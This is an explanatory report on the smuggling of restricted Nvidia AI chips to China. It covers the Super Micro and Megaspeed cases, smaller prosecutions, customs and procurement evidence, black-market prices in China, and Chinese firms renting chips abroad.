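Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. This route would not have looked odd, since much of the world's server trade runs through Taiwan and new data centres were opening across Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

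That last leg needed a licence, and nobody had one. The earlier legs needed one too if the people arranging them already knew where the servers were going, because US rules cover a product's final destination as well as its next stop. Much of the case therefore depends on what the defendants knew. Prosecutors say they have encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to send them.

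The $2.5 billion worth of servers that news reports often say the men smuggled is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of goods reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. The full amount is probably well above that, since the period covers about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly ran for two years. Prosecutors do not have to trace every machine because the men are charged with conspiracy, which concerns an agreement to commit a crime.

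Company-1 made about a fifth of its purchases in those three weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports to most of Southeast Asia, was due to take effect on 15 May. That may explain why Company-1 bought so much so quickly, but this is a guess.

### The replica servers

In August 2025 Super Micro audited Company-1 to see whether it still had the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking physical copies, after the real ones had left for China.

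Some of the same replicas were allegedly in a rented warehouse when the US Commerce Department did its own inspection. Surveillance cameras there recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, including by putting labels and serial numbers on them. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether it succeeded.

In an inspection like this, called an end-use check, an officer visits the buyer, looks at the goods and compares them with the sales records. At best, this shows that boxes with the right labels were there that day. The check works better in a running data centre, where the machines draw power and respond to commands. A warehouse full of idle AI servers is itself a warning sign, because each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and loses value as newer chips come out. The audit also came about three months after the largest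 known shipments.

Each of the three men faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They also each faced one count of conspiring to smuggle goods and one of conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years apiece. Liaw, a 71-year-old American citizen, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate the export laws. His plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but a jury would still have to decide whether Liaw took part.

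### The December 2026 indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and brings Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, into the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants diverted servers partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". Oreskovic writes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

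Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. They say one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, and that the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

The military allegation is serious but narrower than some reports suggest. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report carried in The Korea Times, describes chips going "to China, including to the Chinese military", but the US attorney, Jamie McDonald, referred to customers "with ties to the Chinese military". A large Chinese conglomerate can have such ties and still want servers for civilian work. Even so, few other chip cases support the American security argument as strongly.

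The new indictment also describes how the men allegedly got round a compliance hold, which does little if the blocked buyer can order under another company's name. The server maker put the hold on Megaspeed around the end of February 2025. According to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer of the manufacturer because it could not pass the manufacturer's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order would have come to more than 8,000 chips.

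In July 2025 Liaw told Shao that the server maker was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers. "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" he allegedly wrote. Nvidia had stopped sales to Megaspeed the month before. In October *The New York Times* reported on whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips through Megaspeed. Liaw allegedly sent Shao a screenshot of the article, and Shao answered with a sobbing emoji. Prosecutors will presumably use these messages to argue that the men knew where the servers were going, though the request to use a Japanese company is much stronger evidence of that than the emoji.

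Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different businesses. The server maker had stopped dealing with Megaspeed by the end of February 2025, but Company-1's largest known shipments came in April and May, and the server maker was still auditing Company-1 as a customer that August.

Shao is also a fugitive, and the authorities believe he is in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a trial is unlikely unless he travels abroad.

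### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed started as a little-known Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company and began renting out Nvidia chips in 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million that year to $3 billion in 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. It also became an official Nvidia cloud partner, with priority access to chips.

By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or around 136,000 chips. Thairath Online takes these numbers from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and adds that more than half the chips were Blackwells, the generation BIS has never allowed into China. At the average price of about $34,000 a chip, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would have bought about 15,000 chips.

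A Singapore company such as Megaspeed can lawfully import chips into Malaysia, but American officials became suspicious because it had imported more than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, Tom's Hardware reports. Comparing imports with data centre capacity is a sensible check because a data centre's electricity use is hard to hide. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server at about 10 kilowatts for the H100 and 14 for the B200, so running 136,000 chips at once would take roughly 170 to 240 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a small city.

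BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in late 2024. They reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware. The publication calls this unusual for an AI data centre and a possible sign that the chips were awaiting re-export. Reporters later found two employees in the Singapore office who did not know what their company did. In Malaysia they found a small storefront with no engineers.

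In a 2024 presentation, Megaspeed told investors that its largest cluster was in a "specific area", without naming it. Crypto News Navigator, retelling a news investigation, reports that journalists then found a Chinese company with the same branding that was advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai to work on restricted Nvidia chips.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. New data centres often wait months for power or cooling, so crated servers may have arrived early. An operator may also store chips for its customers, or use buildings it has not disclosed. Megaspeed could easily support these explanations with a list of serial numbers and addresses, but it has not published one.

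### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed's ownership matters because companies with a Chinese parent have needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, even outside China. If someone in China really controlled Megaspeed after that date, it could have broken US law without sending any chips to China.

Megaspeed moved away from China on paper in two steps, according to Thairath Online. The gaming company 7Road first sold Megaspeed, its Singapore subsidiary, to Huang Le Ltd., a firm registered in the British Virgin Islands and controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, the month the licence rule took effect, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. A company that wanted to keep buying chips would have had good reason to find a Singaporean owner then, though the timing may be a coincidence.

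C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced Megaspeed's ownership through corporate filings and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. A share register, however, doesn't show who directs a company or funds it. Senator Cotton's office, summarising press reports in a letter, said Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China and that the chips passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions.

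### The inquiries and Megaspeed's reply

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation. This chronology comes from the *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which the departments issued on 16 November, saying that inaccurate information was circulating.

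Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it repeatedly over six months and found "no evidence" of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). This claim fits poorly with the American departments' statement, since they were still pursuing a criminal case 11 months later. Malaysia's ministry did say there was no clear evidence of violations so far, but it asked for more information.

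In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count could answer the main question if the lawyers see the chips running and publish their findings.

Singapore's government has confirmed an inquiry into Megaspeed. Some news reports describe it as an inquiry into export controls, others as one into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. Police investigated Alice Huang but found too little evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed. Singapore later barred her from returning because she had given the police inaccurate information, according to headlines linked from The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Breaking American export rules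 is not automatically a crime in Singapore, so the police finding does not settle whether she or the company broke US law.

Nvidia has shifted its position on whether Megaspeed diverted chips. It had said the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked", but in December 2026 Jensen Huang told lawmakers only that Nvidia had not developed evidence of diversion, and promised to "get to the bottom" of it.

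### Jensen Huang's resignation

On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to the Chinese government. According to the newspaper, investigators watching her in the smuggling inquiry had discovered that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Nvidia's board began an investigation after he acknowledged the relationship. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised.

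Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after further reports about his conduct. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, a day after President Trump publicly called for his return (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump told CNBC that his intervention had been "very important" (Huamani and Madhani 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law, and the December indictment does not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme.

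The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. It refers several times to an "Owner-1", who appears to match her description, according to the Associated Press.

On 30 October, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the New York Times report, according to Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report alleging Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia CEO* (2026). On 9 November, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the spying allegation "groundless" and "nothing but a smear against China", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Neither statement addressed whether Megaspeed's chips had reached China.

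The relationship matters to the chip inquiries mainly because it may have affected how Nvidia treated a customer. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, and Jensen Huang testified that this was because the company would not open some boxes. He also said the relationship continued afterwards, which suggests that it did not protect Megaspeed in June 2025. That does not explain why Nvidia remained willing to sell to Megaspeed for months after American inspectors had seen sealed crates in Malaysia and a server maker had refused the company's business.

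Whether Nvidia knew about any diversion during those months is now in dispute. Huang says it did not. A Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but that his company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

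### Smaller cases

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. The cases differ mainly in where the deception began.

| Case | Value | Alleged route to China | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in about three weeks | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
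| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested, October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Warehouses in the United States | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two more men charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars sought | Thailand | Charged, March 2026 |

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led from Texas, uncovered smuggling through a US company rather than a foreign front company. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling offences in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million to fund the purchases was wired from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked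 AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in related schemes. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought chips while claiming that their customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. It also alleges that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that exporters declared the goods as ordinary computer parts.

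A sale between two American companies needs no export licence, so the seller had little reason to examine the buyer as an exporter would. That left customs as the main remaining check, but officers have to rely on the exporter's description for most shipments. They did stop some shipments, and prosecutors allege that Yuan discussed what story his company could tell to get detained equipment back. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

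The Earthmade case looks more like the Super Micro one. Federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade, a California server business, on 1 October 2026. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers. Some contained A100s and H100s, and others contained RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards, which are powerful enough to fall under the controls.

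In the smallest case, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

Investigators usually reach these schemes late. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals over exports that allegedly began in October 2022, the month of the first controls, and continued for almost three years. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators pieced together the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone. The controls apply to the sale, and the chips had no built-in way to report their location afterward.

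### What customs records show

Researchers can find some diverted chips through customs records, without a court case. In several Asian countries, data companies sell these records, which list the sender, the recipient, the declared value and a description of the goods. If a Vietnamese company imports servers described as containing H100s and then exports similar servers to Hong Kong, it is probably passing on restricted chips.

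C4ADS used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which would buy eight chips, or about one server, at Megaspeed's average price. These look like the work of small traders moving one server at a time, unlike the bulk orders in the Super Micro case, where Company-1 allegedly diverted goods worth 38 times the C4ADS total in about three weeks.

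In an earlier project, for example, C4ADS and *The New York Times* found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips. C4ADS says the company also sent on similar hardware. Customs records describe types of goods and rarely identify individual machines, so a matching import and export make diversion likely but do not prove that the same server made both journeys.

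In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia but not Vietnam or India. Exports of restricted chips to Vietnam have needed licences since 2023, so sending some of the servers there may have broken the rules. The 2023 requirement doesn't cover India either.

C4ADS says its figures "almost certainly understate" the trade, because it counted only chips that the records name explicitly. This method would miss H100s declared as ordinary computer parts, as in Gong's alleged scheme, and goods that never passed through customs. Indictments and press investigations cover much more hardware. Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips they describe and reached a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

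## The resale market inside China

The buyer of a smuggled server is often not the company that will run models on it. Pan, Mo and Chen, reporting for Reuters in April 2026, found that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions. A data centre operator can buy the server instead and rent out its computing power. Distributors began selling B200s in May 2025 to suppliers of data centres that served Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). An AI developer may therefore use smuggled chips without owning them or knowing how they arrived.

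### Small lots and bulk orders

Nvidia makes versions of the H100 and H200 that plug into an ordinary server, so a shop can sell them one at a time to a laboratory or a start-up. Some of this trade is very small. Epoch AI lists a college student who brought in six chips and a Shenzhen merchant who handled 60.

The B200 and B300 are harder to sell this way because they usually come eight to a board. Dealers tend to sell them in complete servers instead, which the buyer can use immediately.

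Shops have only a few dozen chips each, so a company that wants thousands of identical chips for training goes to a broker. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Nvidia requires an on-site inspection for orders that large to check that the equipment is properly installed, and its staff carried one out. Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled. Another broker, "Mike", handled 4,800 chips that cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million.

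It is unclear how much the shops and the large brokers depend on each other. The shops may sell what is left over from bulk shipments, or they may have their own couriers and small importers.

### Three newspaper investigations

In July 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and contacted 25, many of whom had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

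These counts are good evidence that a buyer could easily find a seller in 2024. Analysts have also used them to estimate the volume of trade, but they are much weaker evidence of that, because two shops can advertise the same server and vendors have reason to exaggerate what they can get. The two newspapers probably also found many of the same sellers.

The *Financial Times* relied more on documents for its July 2025 investigation. It examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips. Contracts show prices and quantities, which shop advertisements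 may not, but they do not prove that the chips were delivered.

By then, sellers were advertising openly on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and some compared the supply to a seafood market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. A few were already offering the B300, which Nvidia had not yet begun to ship.

The resale market appeared to consist of many small shops in 2024, but a year later it had at least one very large dealer. Gate of the Era, a company in Anhui province, and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million worth of eight-B200 racks from mid-May, a large part of the total. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* gives the price as $489,000 per rack, which implies about 800 racks, or 6,500 chips.

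Super Micro had assembled the racks, though the *Financial Times* found no evidence that the company was involved in smuggling them. The sales began just as the largest known shipments in the American case against Super Micro's co-founder were ending. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much the two sets of chips overlap.

### The price of an eight-chip server

Prices from those investigations are now badly out of date. In 2024 the *Financial Times* found that Nvidia chips were cheaper to use in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In July 2025 a rack of eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% more than in the United States, and buyers now pay far more for the newest machines.

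In April 2026 a server with eight B300s cost about 7 million yuan in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to Pan and colleagues. At the exchange rate they used, 6.83 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese price was about $1,025,000:

premium = 1,025,000 ÷ 550,000 − 1 = 86%

The Chinese buyer paid about $475,000 extra, or $59,000 per chip. A few months earlier, in late 2025, the same server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States, a premium of 17%. China's value-added tax on imports is 13%, so by this measure smuggling added very little to the price.

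The premium depends heavily on the American price, which the *Financial Times* put at about $400,000 in June 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. The table shows the premium over both American prices, converting the yuan prices at April's exchange rate. For November, it uses the dollar price in the headline of Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. That price is close to the 20 million yuan that dealers were asking for a Blackwell server in late October.

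| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | In dollars | Premium, using Reuters' US price | Premium, using the *Financial Times*' US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $590,000 | 17% | 46% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1,025,000 | 86% | 156% |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan | $1,170,000 | 113% | 193% |
| November 2026 | About 20 million yuan | $2.8 million | 409% | 600% |

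The last row assumes that the American price has not risen since the spring, which is doubtful, and that Downing's "rack" is an eight-chip server. Most of the prices are traders' quotes, and some buyers may have paid less. Even so, the premium has clearly grown a great deal.

The premium reflects risk as well as scarcity, since smugglers who expect to lose more shipments or go to prison will charge more for the shipments that get through. Reuters' sources said that the shortage followed the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*, traders told the *Financial Times* that supplies had shrunk since Washington stepped up its investigations in late 2025, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had tightened their own controls. One trader said it was "becoming increasingly risky for intermediaries to deal in these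 chips".

Older chips help separate the two effects. Servers with A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). Many of these machines had presumably been in China for years, so reselling them carried little smuggling risk. Their price most likely rose because buyers could not get enough computing power of any kind. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with start-ups, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000.

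Demand was also growing fast. Morgan Stanley said that use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, measured by the amount of text processed, had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February and March 2026. The price rise therefore shows that supply, legal and illegal, fell further behind Chinese demand, but not necessarily that fewer chips were coming in.

Some companies that could not afford a B300 server looked into renting one, for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rent, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would need about 37 months to recover the price, and one who had paid 4 million would need about 21, not counting electricity and repairs.

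More chips have come up for sale since the November 2026 US rule on large-scale compute rental. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites CNBC's sources as saying that sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Legitimate buyers in the United States may take the chips. But a smuggler who can resell a server in China for several times the American price can outbid those buyers, so some of this hardware could end up on the black market.

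### Warranty and repair

Nvidia says it provides no service, support or repairs for restricted products in China, and has called building data centres with them "a dead end". An ordinary customer can return a failed part for a replacement, but the owner of a smuggled server who tried to do so would also have to give the manufacturer a serial number, which could expose the dealer who first bought the server.

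Software is less of a problem, because anyone can download CUDA and Nvidia's standard drivers for free. Server firmware is harder to keep current, since manufacturers often reserve updates for customers with a support contract.

Large clusters need frequent repairs. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in GPU memory. If each interruption meant a broken chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, and the owner of 2,000 smuggled chips would have to repair or replace about 180 of them. The real number is probably lower, because a restart clears some faults.

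Independent workshops do much of the repair work. For its video investigation *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), GamersNexus visited Chinese repair shops that salvaged parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips. One repaired up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Such volumes are further evidence that many restricted chips were in use, though some of those repaired may have been A100s and H100s that arrived before the controls.

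A workshop can replace a power component or a connector, but a fault inside the chip generally means finding another chip. Dead boards are valuable because they can supply one. Some workshops also modify gaming cards for AI work. They can double the memory of an RTX 4090, for example, by moving its processor to a new board.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress these difficulties, because it wants governments to believe that smuggling is not worthwhile. Buyers evidently disagree, since they have kept paying more for machines that they know Nvidia will not repair.

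### What Chinese law forbids

American export controls have no force in Chinese law, and China has no general ban on selling the chips they cover. The *Financial Times* found that traders may deal in the chips as long as they pay taxes. GamersNexus likewise says that the trade Washington calls a black market is an ordinary market in China.

Bringing a chip into the country can still break Chinese law, because importers must declare their goods and pay value-added tax, and evading a large amount of tax is a crime. A courier who carries undeclared H100s through customs in a suitcase may therefore break both Chinese and American law, while a dealer who declares a server accurately and pays the tax may break only American law.

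Chinese customs officers have become stricter. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that they had begun checking chip shipments closely at major ports, first to enforce the guidance against buying Nvidia's China-specific products and then also to catch smuggled high-end chips. Previously they had rarely stopped such chips if the importer had paid the duties. In 2026 customs also held back H200s that Washington had licensed. These measures, and the ban on foreign chips in new state-funded data centres, limit what enters China and who may install it, but do not forbid a shop in Shenzhen from reselling an H100 already in the country.

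### Official tolerance

The open advertising is a sign of tolerance, since Chinese regulators can quickly make an app remove material they dislike. Companies have also named restricted chips in official paperwork. LexisNexis (2025) reproduces a news report on several data centre projects, including a June 2025 tender for a computing hub in Urumqi with more than 8,000 H200s. In October that year, a company in Hubei filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for the state-owned operator China Unicom by the following March. The US government had not yet allowed sales of the H200 to China. The project's budget of 307 million yuan works out at 2.4 million yuan per server, enough to cover the black-market price at the time.

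In July 2025 Quartz described Chinese companies' plans to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. That is nearly five times the number of chips Epoch AI calculated from the *Financial Times*' total. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived, and some developers may have named chips they only hoped to get. But the developers expected no trouble from Chinese officials for naming restricted chips in their plans.

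Two reports from 2026 concern hardware rather than plans. In April, a Bloomberg headline reported that a Chinese AI company had told the authorities about $92 million worth of servers with banned Nvidia chips (Lin and Hawkins, 2026, *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers*). The company probably did not expect to be punished, since it volunteered this. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported B300s at another state operator. The chips may belong to one of China Telecom's customers, so the finding does not establish that China Telecom bought them.

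All of this suggests that officials knew about the trade and let it continue. There appears to be no public evidence that they directed it, such as an order to obtain particular chips, state money for a smuggler, or an official who arranged a shipment. A purchase by a state-owned buyer is not enough to show this, because Chinese state companies and universities buy many things without instructions from Beijing.

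Directing the black market would also conflict with the government's other policies. It has been trying to move customers to Huawei and Cambricon, and a steady flow of smuggled Blackwell chips makes that harder. Officials may also disagree among themselves. A city government that wants a data centre has little reason to ask where the chips came from, while a ministry in Beijing may want that data centre to use domestic ones.

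### Purchases by universities

Public procurement records can identify final buyers, which shop counts cannot. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, an average of about $30,000 each. That is less than half the price per H200 in Northwestern Polytechnical University's October 2026 notice, though C4ADS's total may include older, cheaper models.

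The chips were easy to overlook because buyers bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars. The sellers were "uncredentialed companies", presumably meaning they were not recognised dealers in this equipment. An American company checking its customers would be unlikely to find the university's name, because the university dealt only with the last seller in the chain.

Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The government ties mean little, since nearly all Chinese universities are public and C4ADS was searching government records. The defence ties are more important because they show that the kind of institutions the controls were meant to stop can get restricted chips through ordinary purchasing, although they do not show that a weapons project used the chips.

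C4ADS's count of 56 chips does not measure the size of the market. It equals about 0.2% of the number of chips Epoch AI derived from the *Financial Times*' figure, which covers only three months. As in its customs research, C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and private companies, which probably buy most smuggled chips, do not have to publish their purchases. The count also does not measure the share of the trade that goes to military users, because the records leave out most civilian users.

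Even small purchases can matter for some military work. A research group could use a single eight-chip server to train a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage. Such a model is far smaller than one that needs 10²⁶ operations to train, which would take the 56 chips about 140 years if they were all H100s.

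## Renting and owning chips outside China

A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips at home can use chips abroad, either by renting them from a foreign operator's data centre or by having a foreign subsidiary buy them. For years, US law required the subsidiary to get a licence to buy even one restricted chip but let its parent rent tens of thousands without one. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of that difference by requiring licences for large rentals.

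| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents fewer than about 758 H100s from a foreign operator | Lawful | Lawful |
| It rents more than that | Lawful under BIS's published opinions, though BIS's claims about past cases are open to dispute | Needs a licence |
| Its foreign subsidiary buys chips | Needed a licence from November 2023, but the position was unclear between May 2025 and May 2026 | Needs a licence |
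| It rents chips in an American data centre | Lawful | Lawful |
| A foreign operator sends its chips on to China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal |

### Renting without an export

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia sends its code and training data there over the internet and downloads the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on one portable drive. The developer can then run the model in China on domestic chips, as The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes.

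BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation but no chip. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent could also buy the servers without a licence.

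BIS clarified one exception in May 2025, warning that an exporter might need a licence if it knew a data centre would train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few exporters would know that a commercial tenant planned to do this.

A rental can be hard to tell from a disguised purchase. If a Chinese company chooses the servers, pays for them in advance and is their only user, American officials could argue that it is the real buyer and that the seller needed a licence. Aolani, a cloud company that rents Nvidia servers to ByteDance in Malaysia, has said its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them, according to The Decoder. Nvidia also defended the arrangement, saying the export rules allow such clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

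### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from the October 2023 rule, but the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made it uncertain. The 2025 rule replaced a list of controlled countries with a worldwide licence requirement, so a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence, as did almost any other buyer there. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left the rule's text in the regulations and did not restore the earlier text.

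Exporters then had to work out which parts still applied. The law firm Morrison Foerster says there was a "lack of clarity" about provisions that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. An exporter could argue that BIS had suspended the only text that covered a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS could answer that it had suspended the new restrictions without meaning to lift the old ones.

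On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another Country Group D:5 country or Macau needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it operated. BIS presented this as existing law, which implied that the requirement had also covered purchases during the previous year. A company accused of buying chips illegally in that period might still argue that the rules had not given it fair notice.

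The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting. For the next six months, a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a server with eight H100s, but ByteDance could keep renting thousands of servers from Aolani. The November rule settled the question about subsidiaries by removing the worldwide requirement and restoring the older country-based ones.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and other users

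ByteDance's rental in Malaysia is the largest with a published chip count. According to The Online Citizen, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was deploying 36,000 B200s there in a $2.5 billion project. ByteDance had been renting H100s from Aolani since February 2025.

The Malaysian cluster's 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s by total processing performance. If ByteDance used them all for one training run and got 40% of their rated speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. The 10,000 or so H200s that it had received in mainland China by August 2026 would take nine or ten months. The cluster has about 9% as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

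Alibaba and ByteDance have trained recent versions of their main language models, Qwen and Doubao, in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia leased from non-Chinese operators, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. TechSpot, citing the same investigation, says companies moved steadily offshore after April 2025, when Washington stopped H20 sales.

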